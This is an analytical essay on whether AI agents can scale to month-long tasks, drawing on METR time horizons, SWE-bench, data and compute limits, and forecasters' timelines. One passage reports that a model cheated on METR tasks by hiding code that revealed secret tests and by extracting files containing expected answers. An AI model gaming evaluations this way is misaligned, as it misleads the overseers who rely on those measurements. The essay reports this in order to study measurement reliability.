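If only the visible faults matter, the program is as good after 10,000 hours as after 100, with more features, so the agent's mistakes don't limit how long the project can run. If the hidden faults matter, there is still a limit, and the agent can raise it only by writing better tests or making fewer of the mistakes that cause hidden faults.

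The argument also assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes. This is easy when it has saved copies of a program, but not when it has spoiled a chemical sample or angered a customer. The argument further assumes that repairs don't get much harder as the project grows, although a fault in a million lines of code usually takes longer to find than one in a thousand. The agent's notes need correcting too, because a false statement in them can mislead every later worker. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists repairable memory and independent verification among the things long-running agents need. The agent also has to keep making progress, which removing faults does not ensure, because a program without faults can still be badly conceived.

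A reader of the Redwood Research blog reached the same conclusion as Greenblatt by arguing that long projects can be divided. Once a model can do tasks of some length, perhaps eight hours, a coordinating program should be able to split any well-specified project into pieces of that length, and the horizon should then rise sharply. This assumes that somebody can also work out the division within eight hours, or can correct it later with little effort.

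Greenblatt believes that for easily checked software, each doubling of the horizon has already become easier than the last. But an agent can have an unlimited horizon and still fail at some tasks. Suppose it can recover from every mistake on 60% of tasks, while on the other 40% it fails at a constant rate, so that its chance of success halves with every ten hours of task length. It succeeds on at least 60% of tasks at any length, so its 50% horizon is infinite, but its overall success rate falls below 90% once tasks take longer than about four hours. This may be why Greenblatt predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. He notes that success depends mostly on which task the agent gets, and less on luck within a task.

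### Tasks of equal length that divide differently

Rebuilding software is easy to divide and cheap to check, so success at it doesn't show which of the two matters. Researchers could find out with tasks that all take one skilled person about 160 hours but differ in both respects:

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to divide | Rebuild an existing document converter | Summarise the evidence in 300 court files |
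| Hard to divide | Find a difficult proof that a computer can verify | Find out why a factory's output has been falling |

One proposed test of how well a task divides would give it to people first. Some would work on it alone from start to finish, and others would take turns of one day each, with only the notes of those before them. The task divides well if the people taking turns need 1.5 times as many total hours as one person working alone, and badly if they need ten times as many or never finish.

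Agents would then attempt the same tasks. If they do well on the converter and the proof, how easily a task can be checked matters most. If they do well on the converter and the court files, how easily it can be divided matters more, as the commenter on Greenblatt's post suspected. If Byrnes is right, agents will fail on a proof that needs a new concept, even though a computer can check every attempt.

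The researchers should also run each agent in two ways, once with its full history and once with everything except its notes erased every hour. If an agent does nearly as well with the erasures, training a model on hour-long pieces may be enough. If it does much worse, it depends on something missing from its notes, and developers would probably still need to train it on longer work.

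## What measured performance on long tasks shows

In SWE-bench, a model receives real problem reports from open-source Python projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The Skeptic in Patel's 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast debate cites scores of 1.7% for GPT-4 and 4.8% for Claude 2 as evidence that models can't combine complex information over a long piece of work.

Jimenez and colleagues, who created the benchmark, also report 1.96% for Claude 2. A whole project didn't fit into the model's context, so they had to choose which files to show it. Claude 2 scored 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, and 1.96% when a keyword search picked the files. The Skeptic therefore used the numbers more favorable to the models. The models also had to write each repair in a single reply, without running any code. In 2024 the same group let a version of GPT-4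 open files, edit them and run tests, and it solved about 12% of the problems, so part of the original failure came from how the researchers ran the test.

Later scores mostly refer to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had approved for OpenAI. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. It passed 80% before the end of that year. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole set, so to score much above 84%, a model would have to produce the particular solutions the tests accept, by luck or from memory.

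The Skeptic chose a poor example of a long task. OpenAI's reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could solve about nine in ten of the 500 problems in less than an hour each. The rise in scores shows that models learned to make short repairs to large programs, but it is weak evidence about whether they can do month-long jobs.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons cover longer tasks and more years. The table combines figures from METR, Epoch AI, tdo, Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The rows come from different versions of METR's task suite, so small differences between them mean little.

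| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour |
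| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 4 hours |

The measured growth rate of the time horizon depends on the start date. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months over six years. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

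In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in these estimates. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Earlier models changed less, so the correction slightly reduces the estimated recent acceleration.

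In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, but the 80% horizon grew only four- or fivefold. This could mean that models became able to do some long tasks much faster than they became reliable at short ones. It could also result from the logistic curve fitted to the data. That curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, but models do occasionally fail them, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be about 8 hours and 2 hours, and most of the difference in growth between the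 two horizons would disappear.

The newest models are too strong for METR's test, which can find a model's limit only if the model fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that the test can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

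Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

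Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, passes 6 without cheating, passes 8 by cheating and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if it excludes them, and 70% if it counts them as passes. If the model's success rate fell with task length about as gradually as Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would be roughly 4, 16 or 70 hours, respectively.

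METR has since added other kinds of measurement. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model on a fixed budget. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. This kind of measure doesn't run out of harder tasks as quickly, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster. However, the pilot used only one task, and people did part of the work.

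### Length, difficulty and the choice of tasks

The suite behind the 2026 figures in the table has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models had time horizons of one to four hours in 2025, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the six lasting two to four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its models on such contests could therefore raise their measured horizons considerably without making them better at long work in general.

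A METR employee replied to the post that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and showed that a very different curve also produces it. He attributed the trend to the tasks being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. Another commenter thought this made the horizon less impressive. Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, and converting the scores to task length turns that five-point difference into a doubling. The doubling is meaningful outside the test only if the times humans take on the tasks measure something real.

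Those times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Its longest tasks probably take less time than estimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The choice of tasks matters more. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are counted. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in which the model has to optimise something. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

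Longer tasks also tend to be more difficult, which is a harder problem for the argument about long tasks. In an interview with METR's David Rein, Filan compared multiplying two two-digit numbers with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can do the second. Rein answered that METR tries to leave expertise out of the measure and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, but he admitted that this doesn't always work. One of METR's longest tasks is to find two inputs for which a modified security algorithm gives the same output, and he thought it required special knowledge more than a long series of actions.

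GPT-5's results suggest that task length explains only part of a model's success. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if a new model's horizon doubles, it may have learned to keep going for longer, or it may have picked up knowledge it needed for some of the tasks. The scarcity argument is only about learning to keep going for longer.

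Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Epoch AI cites a calculation that would give computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days at chess.

Nearly all of METR's tasks before the November update were self-contained and easy for a program to grade. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from ordinary jobs that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources, and rarely penalize mistakes, which makes it easier for an agent to recover from them. METR's series is good evidence that models can do much longer well-defined software tasks than they could in 2023, but it contains no measurements for tasks that take a month.

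### How much of the growth came from text prediction

METR tests finished models, so its figures don't show which part of the training produced an ability. The timing suggests that outcome-based reinforcement learning contributed a lot. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, and horizons have grown faster since. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the old pace will return in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of compute spending, which is much the same reason Ord gives.

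Vladimir Nesov similarly argued in 2025 that if the acceleration ended soon, it would have brought the older trend forward by less than a year in total. As a rough check, if GPT-4's four-minute horizon in March 2023 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about two hours by February 2026. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is about 17 months ahead of that trend, and the low end of its confidence interval, 5 hours, is about 9 months ahead. Nesov's estimate therefore looks too small, but it is still consistent with the confidence interval.

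The discussion of Nesov's argument also included the stronger claim that the horizons of models without this kind of training had levelled off. A commenter put GPT-4's horizon at 5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4o's at 9 minutes in May 2024, whereas doubling every seven months would have brought it to 20. But GPT-4o was cheaper to run than GPT-4 and probably no larger, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when developers scale up pretraining.

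GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a better test because it was a real increase in scale. The same commenter estimated its horizon at 30 to 40 minutes, while the old trend would have predicted about 49 minutes. That is somewhat below the trend but far from a plateau, and close to what o1 had reached two months earlier with the help of reinforcement learning. The commenter added that GPT-4.5 had been trained on examples of written reasoning, so it wasn't a pure text predictor either.

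Another way to test the claim is to exclude the gains from written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures how well models answer without it. Models like GPT-5.5 then have a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

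That steady growth is evidence against a plateau, but it is much slower than the growth in METR's main series. Doubling every year multiplies a horizon by 4 in two years, while the main series' tenfold yearly growth multiplies it by 100. The comparison is loose, because answering a question in one go is a different test from working on a program with tools. GPT-5.5 has also had reinforcement learning, which may have improved its direct answers. Still, the gap suggests that most of the recent growth came from models working through many steps, which ordinary pretraining trains only indirectly.

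In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so anyone could now check whether OpenAI's models have kept getting better at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Somebody would still have to test those base models on long tasks to see how prediction relates to performance on them.

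The acceleration may have causes other than reinforcement learning. In November 2026, METR published a report based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of benchmarks. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If that is right, AI assistance could have sped up every kind of training, including pretraining.

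80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. The tasks in the index are also easy to check.

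METR's trend is therefore weak evidence that predicting text is enough for long tasks. It is also weak evidence that prediction had reached its limit, because developers stopped relying on prediction alone before anyone could see whether it would keep improving performance.

### Work that is harder to check

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its employees considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Task length is unlikely to explain that second result, since rating an argument doesn't take weeks. Poor judgement may hold agents back on long projects even if they can keep working as long as needed. METR had earlier found that agents' results are substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than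 when automatic checks are used, and Greenblatt's software projects showed a similar weakness.

The largest set of results from ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how often agents complete research tasks inside the company:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
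| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are well below what you would expect from METR's horizons, but they rose quickly, and proportionally more for the longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in an earlier edition of the data, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and people often have to supervise them closely because work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

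Naam reads OpenAI's data much more pessimistically. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for researchers' ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also estimates the horizons that METR's chart would imply for the newest models, based on their scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. These are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

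Naam and OpenAI can both be right. Suppose METR's logistic curve applies to OpenAI's tasks, and that the two ranges in the table stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The four percentages then give these approximate horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

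On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed, so agents got better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are extrapolated from two points to much shorter tasks. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the calculation understates the progress.

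Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its testers are new to each problem, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. The remaining gap could come from missing context, vague instructions or poor judgement, as well as a lack of practice at long tasks.

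At OpenAI, agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work as well as on how long a task took. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a lack of practice at long tasks were the main problem, success should depend mostly on how long a task takes.

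The low score for writing code is surprising, because text contains a vast amount of code and developers can often test it automatically. The coding tasks may have been longer than the monitoring tasks. They may also have required knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, which a model can't get from public text or from practice on other companies' programs.

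## How scaling could stall for lack of training signal

Measurements up to late 2026 show weak spots but no general stall. Scaling could still stall if developers ran out of useful text, or if reinforcement learning became too expensive to keep expanding. Training could also stop helping with work that is expensive to grade or takes weeks to show results. Several of these problems could occur together, but each has its own causes and early signs.

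### Running out of text

Pretraining would stall if developers used up the available text while their models' loss was still too high for long tasks. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

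When the text runs out depends partly on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. If they train the best model they can with a given amount of compute, the text should last until about 2028. Many companies instead train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the usual text per parameter, the text would run out in 2027. The same group's 2022 forecast, that high-quality text would run out by 2024, was too early. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers.

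The remaining text would help only moderately with long tasks. The invented training set of 15 trillion tokens held 15,000 records of month-long projects, so 300 trillion tokens would hold 300,000. If records become rarer with task length as they do in that example, 20 times as much text would make the longest learnable task only 4.5 times longer. Epoch AI finds that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. At that rate, they would use up the remaining text in a little over two years.

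Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, even a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would keep a reducible loss of 0.036 nats per token. By the direct approach's formula, it could write about 630 tokens before a judge ten times slower than an ideal one noticed that the writer wasn't human. Writing a whole scientific paper without being noticed would require training on about 2,400 times the world's text. Passing for human is harder than doing useful work, so this doesn't show that models can't learn to do the work, but it makes them look unlikely to learn it from text alone.

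Developers can keep enlarging their models after the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the gains from this would level off after matching what up to 100 times more compute normally brings. Developers can also reuse the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a text four times worked almost as well as training once on four times as much fresh text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the gains in that study continued until about 16 passes and ended at 40.

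*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models with 300. Larger models trained on the same text reached their lowest loss in fewer passes, with a 127-million-parameter model taking about 15 and a 2-billion-parameter model only four. The paper's fitted curves predict that extra compute beyond the best combination of model size and passes makes the loss worse. The largest model tested was very small by current standards, and the paper measured average loss, which barely reflects whether repeating a text teaches a model to do long tasks such as running projects.

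Another option is to have a model rewrite the text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text. The rewriter turned each document into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers or a mathematical explanation. They then trained a new model, the same size as the rewriter, on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At all four sizes tested, up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture gave a lower loss than any number of passes over the originals alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as compute rose from the equivalent of 3 passes over the originals to 24.

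A model can also surpass a model that wrote some of its training text. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on text that included 32% rewritten by a smaller model. The larger model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the smaller one did, with a tenth of the smaller model's training compute. An earlier study had projected that paraphrased text would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters.

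These results make it less likely that a shortage of text will stop the loss from falling. They are less reassuring about long tasks, because a model that rewrites a document can draw only on that document and what it has already learned. It can turn a biology paper into a tutorial, but it can't recover the failed experiments that the paper leaves out.

The first sign of a text shortage would be that each new base model's loss on fresh text fell less than expected from its compute, while developers repeated and rewrote more of their training text. Outsiders can now check this for one company, OpenAI, using its published perplexity figures. Performance on short tasks would suffer too, since all of pretraining depends on the same text.

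### Reinforcement learning reaches its share of compute

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small share of total training compute. Once it is a large share, it can't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Suppose the total keeps growing fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. Its share rises tenfold in the first year. A second tenfold rise would leave nothing for pretraining, so developers stop at half:

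| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25-fold |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5-fold |
| 4 | 62,500 | 50% | 31,250 | 5-fold |

If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement, the first year brings 1.7 such improvements, the second 1.4, and each later year 0.7. Total compute grows at the same rate throughout, so the same increase in total compute brings less improvement in later years. This is a mild stall, because progress continues at the lower rate.

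Longer tasks would make the problem worse. If attempts become ten times longer each year while the compute for them grows fivefold, developers can run only half as many attempts as the year before. Ord estimated that another GPT-sized improvement would need a millionfold increase in this compute. At fivefold annual growth, that would take 8.6 years. He calculated that such an increase, starting from Grok 4, would use five years of the world's electricity. Better algorithms could lower these requirements, so the argument depends on training methods improving slowly.

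Ord expected other companies to soon devote as large a share of compute to reinforcement learning as xAI had for Grok 4. If they did, the slowdown should have begun by 2026. METR reported that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast after October 2025, which doesn't fit this well, though AI-assisted research may have hidden the effect. This slowdown would appear in time horizons while total compute and the loss of base models continued on their old trends.

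### Judgement stops improving

Automatic tests can grade a program in seconds, but years may pass before anyone knows whether a team chose a good research question. If skills learned from work that can be graded quickly don't carry over to work that can't, models will keep improving at programming and mathematics while their ability to plan research or run an organisation levels off.

Thane Ruthenis made an especially strong version of this prediction in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable at particular tasks, but expected them to fail outside those tasks. He thought using AI systems as graders might help, but only by a fixed amount. In his view, models are good at individual tasks close to their training examples, but can fail at a very similar task that anyone capable of the first could also do. A long project requires a model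 to stay on course far from any memorised example.

Ruthenis's predictions have had mixed results. He expected GPT-5 to improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4. Measured by time horizon, he was correct, since GPT-5 brought a roughly fourfold increase and GPT-4.5 a roughly eightfold one. But the fourfold increase took six months and the eightfold one took two years, so the rate of improvement rose. He also wrote that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough, and a year later Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work on very large programs. That work was easy to check, so it still fits the division Ruthenis predicted between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not.

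He made an exception for mathematics, saying that if AI solved it, his other predictions might no longer hold. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Those problems have checkable answers, so the result is much better evidence of what models can do with good graders than of what they can do without them.

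Greenblatt finds that judgement improves more slowly than other skills, and wrote on the Redwood Research blog that AI research judgement equal to that of top experts seemed at least several years away. Later, in August 2026, AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement. But the tasks had verifiable outcomes, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to questions nobody can check.

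A model that carries out every instruction perfectly can still fail at a project because of weak judgement. If any of 20 decisions can ruin the project and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds about 12% of the time.

This kind of stall has no predictable start date, and it may already have begun. METR found that none of the tests its AI systems designed were useful, which shows that the systems' judgement is weak but not that it has stopped improving. To show that, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same kinds of decision and have experts rate the decisions without knowing which model made them. If the ratings stayed flat while scores on automatically graded tasks kept rising, judgement would have levelled off.

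### Practice takes too long

Some tasks take weeks of real time, however fast the model is. An agent can write in a day the code that takes a person a month, but it can't hurry a cell culture, a sales campaign or the training of another large model. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model practise in parallel, day and night, for a year:

| Time per attempt | Successive attempts by each copy | Attempts by all copies |
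|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 87.6 million |
| 1 month | 12 | 120,000 |

Running more copies of a model increases the number of attempts in each round of practice, but not the number of rounds in which the model can learn from its results and try again. If each attempt takes a month, there can be at most 12 rounds a year, so a curriculum that requires 100 rounds would take more than eight years.

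Whether 120,000 attempts are enough depends on how much the model still has to learn. At one bit per grade, the copies could gather 10,000 bits in the first month, but a million bits would take at least eight years. The limit matters much less if models learn to use experience as well as people do.

Cost may become a problem before time does. If each attempt requires $10,000 worth of laboratory work, 120,000 attempts cost $1.2 billion. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning generally won't be viable with resources on the scale that AI systems use in real work, but he adds that skills from cheaper tasks might transfer fairly easily. Developers can also partly close the gap between training and real work by letting agents practise with resources that cost many times more than running the agents.

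This limit would start to matter once models had mastered work that takes hours or days of real time. The first sign would be that agents kept getting better at month-long software projects, which they can practise quickly, but not at laboratory or business projects that take people equally long. The limit would be less serious if simulations could replace the slow parts of these projects, so developers facing it would probably invest heavily in simulators.

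### Reasons to expect no stall

All four arguments are weaker if skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, published in August 2026, Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, argued, much as Alexander did, that lengthening tasks takes fewer new skills once they are already long. He said that Kokotajlo, when he began work on *AI 2027* in 2024, thought models were already very good at everything except long tasks. Developers had barely trained models on such tasks, so Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough.

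Lifland puts 90% on time horizons growing faster than exponentially with effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms and data. Suppose each doubling takes 90% as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. All the doublings together then take only ten times as many as the first:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 10

If each doubling of the task horizon takes 90% as much effort as the one before, all the doublings together take only 10 times the effort of the first, and the horizon then becomes infinite. At 99%, the total is 100 times the effort of the first, and the horizon grows almost exponentially for a long time. The difference hardly matters for month-long tasks, because a horizon of 16 hours needs only 3.4 more doublings to reach 167 hours, about one working month. At 90%, those 3.4 doublings take about as much effort as 3.0 doublings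 like the first.

Lifland said he found it hard to state the argument formally. He also expected that as models improved, their success would decline more gradually with task length, but said this didn't seem to be happening yet. The experiments on chains of sums and on puzzles support transfer to somewhat longer tasks of the same kind, but a month of laboratory work is much longer and a different kind of task.

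Deployment could give agents practice that developers can't arrange themselves. If a million customers each gave an agent one month-long project every month, the agents would complete 12 million a year, a hundred times as many as the 10,000 copies. Customers would also judge the work in ways no automatic test can, by accepting, correcting or cancelling it. But their reactions are noisy grades, much of the work is confidential, and a customer may approve a plan that fails a year later. Greenblatt notes that training models while people use them has drawbacks. Each project would also still take a month, which limits training to 12 rounds a year.

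Researchers may also find methods that need fewer examples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how best to use a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. The best recipe combined repeated text, larger models, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising) and the averaged predictions of several separately trained models. It reached the same loss as the baseline with 5.17 times less text. Continuing to train a model on mathematical text gave a 17.5-fold gain. The researchers also compressed a group of models into one that was eight times smaller and kept 83% of the group's benefit. The main result used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the world's usable text, although the fitted curves predict a similar gain with more. Nobody has shown that the gain applies to records of long projects.

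AI systems could speed up this research. Greenblatt lists small, cheap experiments among the parts of AI research that agents might do well, and the loss on held-out text is an almost ideal automatic grade. So agents may be better suited to finding ways to use text more efficiently than to most other research. But he warns that such experiments might depend on good ideas, and that most AI research requires either judgement or expensive tests. If AI systems' judgement stops improving, the search for ways around the other limits could therefore slow too.

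Villalobos and colleagues were optimistic for a simpler reason. Leading companies had spent far less on acquiring data than on compute, and the researchers expected a data shortage to reverse this. They thought progress beyond 2030 would require new methods, which would probably be found because so much money was going into the search.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts that include a slowdown attribute at least part of it to money, chips or power. Those limits alone would slow scaling but not stall it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new chips will double each year, which can't continue for long. With total compute growing only 2.5-fold a year, the growth of reinforcement learning would also slow further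 once it had reached its full share of compute.

The next table includes two milestones from AI research. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. "Research parity" is the point at which the company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to using 2020 AI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expectation | Main reason for any slowdown |
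|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | AGI in 5 to 15 years, through a different approach | Scarce signal |
| Nesov | 2025 | 50% time horizon above one month by 2030–2032, 80% horizon still below it | Money and power, plus the limit on reinforcement learning's share |
| Ord | October 2025 | Less progress from training compute, more from longer thinking; no date | Scarce signal and its cost |
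| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Research parity in early 2031 (median) | Chips and money, plus slow progress in judgement |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (median) | No specific limit |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2030 (median) | Chips, money and staff |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 (60%) or January 2035 (80%) | Mostly unknown factors |

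Besides the limit on reinforcement learning, Nesov's main concern was data centres. He expected one-gigawatt sites in 2026 but doubted that any AI company would have a five-gigawatt site by 2028. Such a site would cost about $200 billion, so he expected growth to slow even more after that. His dates now look late. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would pass a working month in early 2028, although the 16-hour figure is at the edge of what METR can measure.

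Greenblatt revised his forecast in the opposite direction from Ord. In early 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%, because new models had exceeded his expectations and agents had completed huge software projects sooner than he thought they would. He still expects growth in compute to start slowing within about three years because of limits on chip production or investment, and he saw early signs of a slowdown in the supply of memory chips. Cotra's median forecast for a similar milestone is early 2030, a year earlier than his.

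AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecasts for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 for Lifland. It shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

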